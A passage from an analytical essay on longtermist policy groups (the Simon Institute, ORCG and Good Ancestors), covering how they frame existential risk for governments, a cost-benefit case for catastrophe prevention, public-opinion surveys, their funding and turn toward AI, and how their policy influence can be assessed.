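These complaints concerned extinction, its probability and its remedies, not the word "longterm" or future generations. The founders' guess about their name therefore held up better in the first year than their hope of discussing existential risk directly. The institute adapted by starting from shared experience, using COVID-19 and the nuclear danger around the war in Ukraine to show how easily things could get worse. It also avoided concentrating on a single threat, such as AI, for fear of seeming partisan, and planned at least two studies of how people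 in different parts of the UN system react to talk of existential risk.

Even the gentler vocabulary had critics at the UN. Devex reported that officials feared the futuristic branding of Guterres's plans might backfire. Some poorer countries suspected a gimmick to rename existing programmes and distract from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and development. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, doubted that many diplomats had changed how they think. He called the long-term perspective "a fascinating thing to discuss at a diplomatic dinner party" but not something they would base their work on the next morning. His remark is relevant to the Simon Institute, which counted a dinner with diplomats among its main successes that year.

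### A case that counts only the living

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to longtermism. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, to the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

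They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. If such a catastrophe killed 5 billion people, at least five-ninths of humanity would die, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a road accident.

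They then estimate the cost of a ten-year programme for the United States, which includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

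To compare lives with money, they use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one of them would be saved. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for a life is about $7 million, and its main figure is $11.8 million.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
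|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points | At least 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the whole benefit arrives in ten years | Discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans already alive | About 80% | $517 billion |
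| Cost of the programme | Paid at the start | $400 billion |

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even when the calculation leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. The assumptions are also cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

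The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point cut in risk, which they support mainly with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ only in what we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. For Americans now alive, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.08 points, not far below 0.1. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the programme would have to remove more than 40% of the remaining risk to be worth its cost. A finance ministry could therefore accept the method but reject the conclusion because it doubts the estimates.

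Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics, which account for more than 90% of the itemised cost. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has seen roughly one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. This calculation doesn't rely on guesses about events that have never happened. No similar calculation supports the spending on AI, though at about $10 billion it is a small part of the total.

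The argument is weaker for the countries where the Simon Institute, ORCG and Good Ancestors work. Australia has about 27 million people, so the same programme would bring it roughly $53 billion in benefits but still cost $400 billion. A poorer country would also use a lower value for each life, because its citizens can afford to pay less to avoid a risk. Shulman and Thornley expect governments to share the cost of measures too expensive for one of them, but somebody has to negotiate that, as Stauffer and Seifert had argued.

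Cheap national measures easily pass a cost-benefit test. Australia's AI safety institute costs a little under A$30 million over four years. If an Australian life is valued at A$7 million, the institute would pay for itself by saving about four lives on average, which would require cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 3.5 million. Few people could deny that a reduction this small is possible, though nobody could ever show that it had happened.

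ORCG published a Spanish translation of the paper. Its argument suits a group that has to persuade ministries, because civil servants must often show that a policy is worth its cost. It is less useful with voters and politicians, few of whom care about the value of a statistical life.

### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but do not want governments to adopt it. If the non-existence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice today. They give the examples of a government paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, building self-sufficient underground colonies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures. No democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

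They also think it would achieve little more than cost-benefit analysis would. Governments now spend so little on prevention that the best measures for saving present lives are also among the best for preventing extinction. Each further measure adds less, because it partly does the same job as the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes, and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the total by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories reduce the total by only a quarter of a point.

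That leaves what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do very little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Longtermists can make the case for these goods to the public, and governments can count what citizens would pay for them out of moral conviction as a benefit. US regulators have similarly counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

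On this view, longtermists should explain their philosophy to citizens and bring ordinary cost-benefit arguments to ministries. Groups outside the United States and Britain have tended to explain longtermism mainly to effective altruists, and to speak to the public about pandemics, trust in AI or disaster planning. Speaking to the public about these topics wins support for particular measures but does little to raise the amount people would pay to benefit the distant future.

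The claim that ordinary policy achieves most of the benefit is least certain for AI. Cost-benefit analysis would justify funding safety research, but it might not justify a long delay in developing the technology, because people now alive would lose new medicines and cheaper goods. A longtermist who shares Ord's 10% estimate might think the delay well worth it.

### The words each group uses

| Words | Who has used them | Audience | What they leave out |
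|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations, long-term governance | Simon Institute | UN diplomats | How far ahead to look |
| Disaster risk, technological hazards | Simon Institute, ORCG | Disaster agencies | Why extinction would be worse than other disasters |
| Global catastrophic risk | ORCG | Ministries and researchers | The value of people not yet born |
| Rapid or transformative technology, foundation models | Simon Institute | Diplomats who negotiate on AI | Dangers that do not come from new technology |
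| Good ancestors | The Australian charity, as its name | Officials, donors and the public | Probabilities and numbers of people |
| National security, sovereign expertise | Good Ancestors' chief executive | Defence and foreign-policy readers | The interests of other countries |

In its theory of change, ORCG argues that a group must adapt both the way it expresses its ideas and the language it uses, and must understand the interests, motives and needs of the people it addresses. At first, it hopes only that global catastrophic risk will begin to have a place in how decision-makers think. A disaster official in Buenos Aires already has forms, budgets and colleagues for "risk scenarios", so she can immediately use a report written in those terms.

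The phrase "good ancestors" shifts attention from the claims of unborn people to the character of people now alive. Most people would like their grandchildren to think well of them, and they can want that without believing that trillions of lives are at stake. The philosopher Roman Krznaric gave his 2020 book a similar title, *The Good Ancestor*. The organisation Good Ancestors instead describes its work to funders as advocacy for policies against "global catastrophic risks" such as pandemics and AI.

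The language of national security reaches powerful ministries quickly, but it encourages governments to keep knowledge about dangerous systems from rivals, whereas most longtermist proposals need countries to share it. Sadler could use this language comfortably because he had worked on counter-terrorism and cyber security, and because the institute he wanted would serve Australia whether or not other countries cooperated.

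### What surveys show

Martínez and Winter think longtermists worry too much about seeming strange. They asked more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 adults in the United States how much their country's legal system protects various groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both samples wanted people in the far future to have two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought the law gave them. That was about as much as they thought present people already had. Conservatives and liberals gave similar answers.

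About three-quarters of the academics agreed that law can feasibly and predictably influence the world at least a century ahead, and 41% said the same of a thousand years.

A later survey by Martínez and Winter, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), covered 2,938 members of the public in ten countries, including Australia, Spain, Chile and Mexico. Participants widely supported more legal protection for future people, and supported giving at least some of them legal personhood and the right to bring a case. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today. This last result comes closest to longtermism, since people can want more protection for their descendants without putting them first.

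Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) found similar goodwill in data from 161,633 people in 35 countries. A sense of responsibility to future generations was widespread, hardly varied with demographic background, and was less tied to political ideology than a sense of personal responsibility for climate change. This supports using the phrase "future generations" with politically mixed audiences.

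People also seem to care more about the future when they think about it. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) ran three studies with 8,775 participants, including a replication in five countries, and found that appeals to protect future generations could widen moral concern to include people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

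Martínez and Winter go too far in concluding that legal longtermism has a "democratic mandate". A scale from 0 to 100 lets people give everyone more protection without giving anything up, and a taxpayer who scores future people at 80 may still vote against a levy to pay for refuges. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026), who surveyed people in seven countries on twelve principles of fairness between generations, start by noting that turning demanding principles into concrete policies often causes friction. Research on specific proposals started late. When Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies asked people in six countries about ten possible institutions for future generations, it found no earlier research on public attitudes to such bodies, although the UN was already considering some of its own.

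The surveys also provide little evidence about officials. The legal academics are the closest group, but they don't have to defend a budget or follow a minister's instructions. An official may care deeply about her great-grandchildren and still refuse to put extinction on an agenda, because her office has no mandate for it and her colleagues may think her odd. According to The Conversation (2026), two surveys with 1,000 American respondents in all found that people care substantially about future generations but underestimate how much other Americans do. Those two surveys did not ask officials, but if officials misjudge the public in the same way, they may avoid the subject partly for fear of a reaction that would not come.

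### The charge of concealment

The softer vocabulary can make people suspect that it hides the real aim. In 2022 the Simon Institute told effective altruists that it had a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" at the heart of institutions that can claim to speak for all humanity. A year later its submission on the Global Digital Compact mentioned neither future generations nor existential risk. The founders had also written that longtermists inside the UN, the EU and the United States supported them but could not say so publicly because of their jobs. A diplomat who learned this after a friendly course on foresight might feel that the course had been an attempt to recruit her.

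The phrase "future generations" raises a different suspicion. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a critical essay that shares its title with MacAskill's book, argues that talk of obligations to future generations can be an excuse for delaying justice for poor communities that already suffer from pollution and extraction. Some governments of poorer countries had already suspected something similar of Guterres's plans.

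The groups were not very secretive. The Simon Institute published its ambitions on a public forum, under its founders' names. It acknowledged framing its work differently for researchers and for officials, and said it had to explain those choices to both. Good Ancestors told the Australian government, in a submission on cyber security, that it was dedicated to improving humanity's long-term future. Few officials read effective altruist forums, though, so publishing there is formally transparent but does little to inform them.

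Shulman and Thornley offer the best reply, because they deal with what longtermists do in private as well as what they say in public. They want longtermists to commit, as far as possible, to asking governments only for what cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral convictions would support, rather than making those arguments in public and quietly pressing officials for more. One reason is respect for fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that people who fear longtermists would sacrifice the present if they could will try to keep them out of politics, and both sides would then lose measures they agree on. Shulman and Thornley also want governments to write this test into law, so that the public need not rely on longtermists' good faith.

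If a group keeps to that commitment, its deeper motive matters little to the official it advises. She can judge a plan to store water or share data on sick animals by whether it works, just as she could judge a church's proposal on homelessness without sharing its theology. The commitment also answers much of the charge that longtermists neglect the present, since every life in the calculation could belong to someone now alive. But a village with a polluted river may still lose out when a government has money for only one programme.

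The motive matters more when an official asks which danger should come first. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Someone who counts only present lives would therefore give nuclear risk a higher priority than a longtermist would. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strictly longtermist government would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. An official who asks a longtermist group how to divide such a budget needs to know what the group believes about the distant future, because that can change its advice.

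## Who pays, and why the work narrowed to AI

The Simon Institute, ORCG and Good Ancestors have all relied on donors who already cared about catastrophic risk, and all three now do much or most of their work on AI. They may have shifted to AI because it became more dangerous, or because donors would fund little else. An official who asks a longtermist group how to rank risks might therefore also ask who funds it.

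### The Simon Institute's first donors

In 2021 the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance sent EA Funds six proposals totalling about $600,000 and received $46,000. According to the institute, the funders worried that it had ambitious public plans but little record of doing policy work without causing harm. They also found an organisation harder to judge than two individuals, and feared it would be harder to close if it failed. They funded a minimal version to see how it did before deciding on more funding after March 2022, and the institute agreed not to seek any other grant above CHF 100,000 until then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, turned down a separate application without comment.

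The institute also had local funders. The Swiss foreign ministry's international law directorate agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on governing existential risk. The institute's partnership with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface brought in CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise, and private donors gave about CHF 68,000. With the EA Funds grant, the total was roughly CHF 190,000. The institute reported receiving only CHF 144,000 (about $156,000), presumably because some of the money had not yet arrived.

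In April 2022 Seifert's salary was secure only until June. The institute published three budgets:

- CHF 600,000 would let both founders work full-time for two years.
- CHF 4 million would pay for a team on *Our Common Agenda* until 2025.
- CHF 8 million would also pay for specialist teams on biosecurity and AI.

So a year before it narrowed to AI, the institute regarded an AI team as something to add if money were plentiful.

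For a few months that seemed possible. By July the institute had $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its entry on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site. Together these came to nearly twice the smallest budget.

### What the FTX collapse cost

The Future Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The EA Forum page *Future Fund* dates the fund's launch to February 2022 and puts its total grants at around $100 million. FTX collapsed that November, and Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022) reported that the fund's whole team, including William MacAskill, resigned within days.

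About two-thirds of the support the Simon Institute had won by July came from this one fund. The record does not show how much the fund had paid out, so the size of the institute's loss is unconfirmed. Fortune (2022) reported that the news organisation ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, and then learned that the rest was on hold. MalaysiaNow's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) described academics who feared having to return grants they had already received. The administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim its recent gifts to repay creditors, and a small think tank that had spent its grant on salaries would struggle to return the money.

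The institute survived and published its study with UNDRR the following year. ORCG started three months after the collapse, so it had no Future Fund grant of its own. It is unconfirmed whether its forerunner or Good Ancestors had expected money from the fund.

### The donors since

The two largest known sources since then are Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund. Open Philanthropy gave the Simon Institute about $730,000 a year for two years, nearly five times what the institute received in its first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Tallinn's grants in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

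| Recipient | Funder | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute | Open Philanthropy | Date unconfirmed | $1,461,194 over two years | General support, filed under AI risk |
| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $364,000 | General support |
| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Good Ancestors | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $171,000 | General support |
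| Good Ancestors | ACX Grants | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Its policy work |
| Good Ancestors | Britain's AI Security Institute | By 2025 | Unconfirmed | Research on novel AI risks |
| ORCG | Longview Philanthropy | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Work on carrying out the EU's AI Act |
| ORCG | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | Unconfirmed | A project called AI Risk Explorer |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are recommended grants, which Jaan Tallinn normally pays but can still decline. No 2026 grant to any of the three groups is confirmed.

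In each funding round, a dozen advisers to Tallinn's fund estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a group open, while a later $50,000 might only pay for an extra conference. Software uses these estimates to simulate how each adviser would divide the money. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each adviser and can adjust the final amounts.

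Pour Demain in Switzerland and Langsikt in Norway also received grants in the 2024 round, of $70,000 and $199,000 respectively. Both think tanks have therefore been funded by one of the Simon Institute's main donors, and in 2022 the Simon Institute described Pour Demain as similar to itself. These links don't show that either is longtermist, since an AI governance laboratory at Brown University received $326,000 in the same round.

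### How far each group narrowed

The Simon Institute's focus changed the most. In 2022 it avoided concentrating on AI because it did not want to look partisan. Digital Watch dates the change to 2023 and describes the institute's current work as "frontier AI diplomacy". It explains the change by saying that AI is one of the most consequential technologies of our time.

Good Ancestors still works on pandemics and disasters, but four-fifths of its effort goes to AI safety. Its early submissions to government gave much more attention to volcanoes and engineered diseases.

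ORCG did not narrow in the same way, and in 2024 it still worked in four areas: AI, pandemics, food and national risk management. Its review of that year listed 17 written products, of which nine were about AI, five about biological risk, two about food and one about catastrophic risk in general. The 17 included two papers that journals had not yet accepted. ORCG reported that its AI work had money through 2025, but that shortages in other areas "could jeopardize our continued progress".

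### Did they follow the risk or the money?

Any shift toward AI in the Simon Institute's work in 2023 could be explained by either its loss of funding or the growing interest in AI, because both began in the same month. FTX, the institute's largest known donor, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and AI quickly became widely known among diplomats.

Some evidence suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Donors already favoured AI when the institute chose to work on risk in general. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to other projects on global catastrophe, according to figures that *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) took from the foundation's database. An organisation guided only by funding would have chosen AI in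 2021. The institute was also interested in AI before FTX collapsed. In its 2022 plan for the UN, it sought to have the Global Digital Compact cover the safety of very advanced AI.

The terms of the Open Philanthropy grant suggest the opposite. The foundation filed it under AI, yet its notice describes the institute as a think tank that works on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists the same grant but describes the institute as devoted to frontier AI. If the first description dates from the award, Open Philanthropy was supporting the institute for its AI work while the institute still had a broader purpose. The grant was for general support, so the institute could still have used it for more work on volcanoes or pandemics. But because the grant came from the AI department, a director hoping for a second one would have had a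 reason to favour AI work.

Growth in the risk does not fully explain the shift, because effective altruists prefer neglected dangers, and after ChatGPT governments, universities and companies all hired people to work on AI. By that test, AI should have become less attractive in 2023, and food supplies in a nuclear winter more attractive. A better explanation is that the chance of achieving something rose. The EU was finishing its AI Act, UN members were negotiating the Compact, and the Australian government was asking for advice on AI rules, but no government was asking how to feed people without sunlight. This would also explain why three groups in such different places moved in the same direction at about the same time.

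In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology (IISD, 2026). The warning supports the concern about AI, but it cannot explain why the groups turned to AI earlier.

Funding best explains why ORCG narrowed its work to AI. Its staff wanted to work in all four areas and publicly asked for donations to do so, but only AI had secure funding. Some work outside AI did attract large sums. In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, one of the largest amounts in the round. It recommended only $30,000 for ALLFED, ORCG's partner on food, down from $113,000 the year before and less than 0.1% of the $34 million total. There were very few possible funders for a study of how Argentina could survive a nuclear winter, however good it was.

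Good Ancestors seems to have narrowed its work to AI more out of conviction than for funding. It told potential donors that there was little time to influence policy because of "AI timelines", meaning estimates of how soon extremely capable systems will arrive. That is weak evidence of conviction, since the donors shared this view, but the charity had already campaigned on AI for two years, and its grant from Tallinn's fund let it choose its own subjects.

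The two explanations are also hard to separate because donors and staff belong to the same community and read the same authors. Ord's estimate that AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe influenced both groups. Donors probably did not have to change what staff believed, but they could decide which of the staff's concerns became paid jobs. As a result, it matters more whether the community's ranking of dangers is right.

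### Cremer and Kemp's objection

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp thought the community was badly placed to make that ranking alone. Both were insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped to found.

Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk had grown out of three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to become, or give way to, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, the right choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs imply that it would be a catastrophe if humanity never reached the highest level of technology. A future in which people lived sustainably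 and fairly for a billion years, without much further invention, would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which Cremer and Kemp expected most people to find strange.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unpopular view can still be true. They argued that it is risky to let a single uncommon view settle the definitions, because nobody knows which moral theory is correct or how likely the worst dangers are. The definitions affect which risks researchers study and which policies they recommend. Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes total utilitarians. They also cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. The second survey is weak evidence about the longtermists of 2021, most of whom never joined that association.

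They used the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite, a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that standard they called the field "decidedly elitist", and they noted that much of its money came from a few very rich people. They wanted a more diverse field and public deliberation over what it recommends.

For groups outside the United States and Britain, the donors are also far from the people the work affects. ORCG's advice to Latin American ministries depends partly on what Open Philanthropy, in California, and Longview, in London, are willing to fund. If nobody pays ORCG to write a proposal for animal disease surveillance, a Guatemalan health official never sees one and cannot object to its absence. Cremer and Kemp's argument about power applies more to the donors here than to the groups, because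 ORCG cannot make a ministry do anything, while its donors largely determine what it can offer.

### Replies

The backgrounds of the groups' staff are a good answer to the complaint that foreigners are telling governments what to do, but they do less to answer the complaint about uniformity. Sadler is a former Australian public servant, ORCG's researchers know the region's institutions, and Stauffer and Seifert already knew Geneva well when they opened an institute there. However, Good Ancestors used recent grants to recruit Luke Freeman, who used to run Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities. In 2024, Tallinn's fund also supported ALLFED and Global Shield, two other charities where Sadler sits on the board or advisory board.

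Good Ancestors also tries not to depend on one donor, and does not want any donor to provide more than half of its income. If a foundation offered $500,000 and everyone else together gave $300,000, the charity would accept only $300,000 from the foundation. Each small gift therefore allows it to accept the same amount again from a large donor. The rule gives the charity some protection if a donor fails, as FTX did, or makes demands, but less if its donors all think alike. Scott Alexander, whose blog gives ACX Grants its name, was one of the named advisers in the 2024 round that recommended money for Good Ancestors. Finding donors is difficult because Australia has few large philanthropists and most international donors in this field concentrate on the United States.

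Another reply is that anyone can read ORCG's reports or Good Ancestors' submissions and publish a rebuttal, as one reader did with ORCG's regional report. But part of the work is private. Good Ancestors says it cannot share all its evidence of success publicly, and the Simon Institute advises individual policymakers in confidence. Private advice is normal in politics, and companies give a great deal of it, but outsiders cannot correct it.

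The strongest reply is that the groups only make proposals, which governments can accept or reject. Australia's government dropped the AI guardrails that Good Ancestors had supported, and UN members rejected most of what the Simon Institute wanted in the Compact. An elected minister who accepts a proposal can lose office over it. The reply is weaker at the UN, where many of the governments are not elected, and it does not cover matters that never reach a minister.

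Concern about AI is also no longer confined to one community. According to the United Nations, the members of its panel come from every region and do not answer to any government or company, so their warning about safeguards is harder to dismiss as the view of a few wealthy enthusiasts. But the panel covers only AI, so it has no reason to compare AI with pandemics or failed harvests, and the donors' preferences matter most in that comparison.

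Cremer and Kemp's remedy would be to ask the people concerned. ORCG could choose a few dozen Guatemalans by lot, give them time and expert witnesses, ask them to rank its list of dangers, and publish their ranking beside its own. They might well rank floods and ordinary infections above AI. Cremer and Kemp would let experts reject such a judgement if they had strong arguments, but ORCG would then have to make those arguments to Guatemalans as well as to its donors.

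## Whether these groups changed what governments did

Donors can decide which proposals a group writes, but only a government can carry them out. These groups have seldom shown that a government acted because they asked, and even when they have, the action may not matter much. A group could write every word of a UN paragraph that nobody acts on, or add one sentence to a law that binds the largest AI companies. A fair judgement therefore needs evidence of both how much the group contributed to a result and how much the result matters.

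### How researchers judge influence

The simplest way to judge a group's influence is to compare what it asked for with what governments adopted. Of the ten things the Simon Institute sought in the Pact for the Future and its annexes, governments adopted three outright. This score can be misleading, because a group that asks only for what negotiators already favour will score well without changing anything, while a group that moves the text slightly towards a radical proposal will score zero.

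Researchers also compare drafts of a proposal to see who wrote which words and when. Dates alone can rule out a claim, as they did for Stauffer's speech in New York. If a group got a chapter into a national plan, the plan will contain that chapter. Political scientists call a check for such necessary evidence a hoop test. A claim that fails can be rejected, but one that passes may still be false. They call evidence a smoking gun if it would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as an odd phrase or mistake that an official text shares with a group's paper. The absence of such evidence proves little, since officials usually rewrite what they borrow.

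Counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation, is the hardest thing to establish. Researchers cannot observe the second outcome, so they look for the closest available comparison, such as a similar country that had no campaign or another request that the same group made to the same government.

Most of the evidence about these groups comes from the groups themselves, often in documents that also ask for money, which gives them a reason to emphasise successes. Even a scrupulous founder remembers her own meetings better than other people's. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance acknowledged this uncertainty in 2022, calling its counterfactual estimates "at best, educated guesses". It promised a more systematic assessment later that year and an evaluation after the Summit of the Future. Whether it published either is unconfirmed.

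Self-reporting can also understate influence. Good Ancestors keeps some of its evidence private, and an official who took a group's advice may not want anyone to know. But groups that achieved nothing and closed leave few documents, so the surviving record probably makes the work look more successful than it was.

### The price of a dinner

In November 2021, the Simon Institute arranged a dinner where Oxford biosecurity researchers met senior diplomats. The institute put the cost at $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A longtermist who makes grants for biosecurity told the institute that they would have paid about $50,000 for the dinner, seven or eight times as much.

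The $50,000 is what one sympathetic funder said, after the event, that it had been worth. The figure is useful because a grantmaker has some idea of what else $50,000 could buy. But the grantmaker did not pay it, and the institute reported it while asking readers for several million dollars. The figure also reflects the contacts and inside information the researchers gained. It does not measure any change in the Biological Weapons Convention or in any government's policy, and it leaves out the researchers' travel and the diplomats' time.

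It also doesn't account for what the researchers might have managed alone. The institute claimed only that without its help they would have been "less likely" to see diplomacy so closely, and unlikely to meet key people in such an informal setting. A commenter asked how much less likely. The table uses the higher cost to show why the answer matters.

| Chance that the researchers would have gained as much anyway | Value the institute added | Multiple of the $7,000 cost |
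|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 7.1 |
| 30% | $35,000 | 5 |
| 60% | $20,000 | 2.9 |
| 86% | $7,000 | 1 |

If the grantmaker's figure is right, the dinner was therefore good value unless the researchers would almost certainly have done as well by themselves. But the dinner is a poor guide to the institute as a whole, because it was the only event that year whose monetary value the institute estimated, and the institute considered it among its best. Its estimated value was less than a third of the institute's income that year, so the case for the institute had to rest mostly on work with no such estimate.

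### Credit for joint work

More broadly, the same commenter was unsure what share of any result belonged to the institute, since it had mostly worked through collaborations. For example, it designed a 2021 workshop with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Suppose the workshop was worth 100 units, and that the centre alone could have run a weaker version worth 40, while the institute alone could have run nothing. The institute's counterfactual impact is then 60 units and the centre's is 100, so if each claims its full impact, together they take credit for 160 units of a workshop worth 100.

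The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, prevents this. It credits each partner with the average of what that partner adds across every order in which the partners could have joined. If the centre starts, it adds 40 and the institute then adds 60. If the institute starts, it adds nothing and the centre then adds 100. The institute's average is therefore 30 and the centre's is 70, which add up to 100.

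The right figure depends on what the donor is funding. A donor deciding whether to fund the institute, knowing that the centre will carry on regardless, should use 60. A donor who funds both should use shares that add up to 100, to avoid counting the same result twice. Jaan Tallinn has backed both, so he faces this problem in practice.

The commenter later decided they had set an inhuman standard for people trying to run an organisation, but still thought the criticism was roughly right. Few two-person charities could calculate such shares, but they could at least name their partners beside each success, as the Simon Institute did.

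### Three outcomes graded

| Outcome | Evidence of a link | Size of the change | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN's midterm review of the Sendai Framework covers existential risk and advanced AI | Strong: a request, a study and citations | Small: wording in an agency's report | Something on technology, probably; existential risk, probably not |
| Australia creates an AI safety institute | Moderate: a long public campaign, but no inside account of the decision | Substantial: a public body with staff and a budget | Probably, though perhaps later |
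| Argentina plans for a loss of sunlight | Weak: ORCG's own account of a working manual | None in the adopted national plan | There is no change in the plan to explain |

The Simon Institute has the best-documented link to policy. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) requested the study, cited it by the institute's account, and published it on the review's website. The order of these events and the public documents they left are close to conclusive evidence of influence.

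Some of the content might have appeared anyway. The International Science Council's separate *Report for the Mid-Term Review of the Sendai Framework* has a section on technological change, which gave UNDRR another reason to discuss technology. Existential risk and advanced AI were more unusual subjects for a disaster agency, and the institute's study is the most likely reason they appeared.

After the 2021 workshop, UNDRR and the International Science Council said they wanted to understand catastrophic risks better. One commenter called this "extremely non-committal" and asked what it could lead to. It led to a commissioned study and then to the note on escalating hazards, so the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's patience was worthwhile, though the Cambridge centre deserves part of the credit for starting the workshop. It is less clear what the wording achieved. The institute expected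 the review to give diplomats "internationally legitimate substance" for dealing with technological risks, but there is no confirmed case of a government using those passages to start a programme or change a budget.

The Australian government did decide to create the institute, but it is uncertain whether the campaign caused that decision. The campaign's best argument was the promise Australia made with its allies in Seoul, which Sadler cited in The Strategist. That promise is also the best reason to think the government might have acted without a campaign. In a note to clients about the decision, the law firm HSF Kramer compared it with what other Seoul signatories had done and did not mention the campaign. This is weak evidence against the campaign's influence, since lawyers' notes to clients seldom discuss lobbying.

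Yet 18 months passed between the promise and the announcement, and promises made at summits often lapse when nobody at home asks about them. The campaign may therefore have affected mainly the timing. If it brought the institute forward by six months, it gained about A$3.7 million worth of work at the present budget of A$7.4 million a year. If the government would otherwise have let the promise lapse, its effect could be far larger.

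The campaign also asked for an AI Act, which allows a rough comparison. Only the request for the institute succeeded in 2025, and the campaign cannot explain the difference because it made both requests. Conditions such as the institute's low cost and lack of opponents do explain it, and they probably mattered more than the campaign, although the campaign may still have prompted ministers to act when they did. Cabinet papers could settle the question, but Australia normally keeps them closed for 20 years.

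The claim that ORCG changed Argentina's national disaster plan fails the hoop test. SINAGIR's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) has ten themes: extreme weather and floods, landslides, volcanoes, earthquakes, technological hazards, fires, droughts, risk communication and scenarios, resilient communities, and the economy. None covers a loss of sunlight or an extreme food catastrophe. The plan also lacks the interministerial working group that *Food Security in Argentina* had recommended to investigate the danger.

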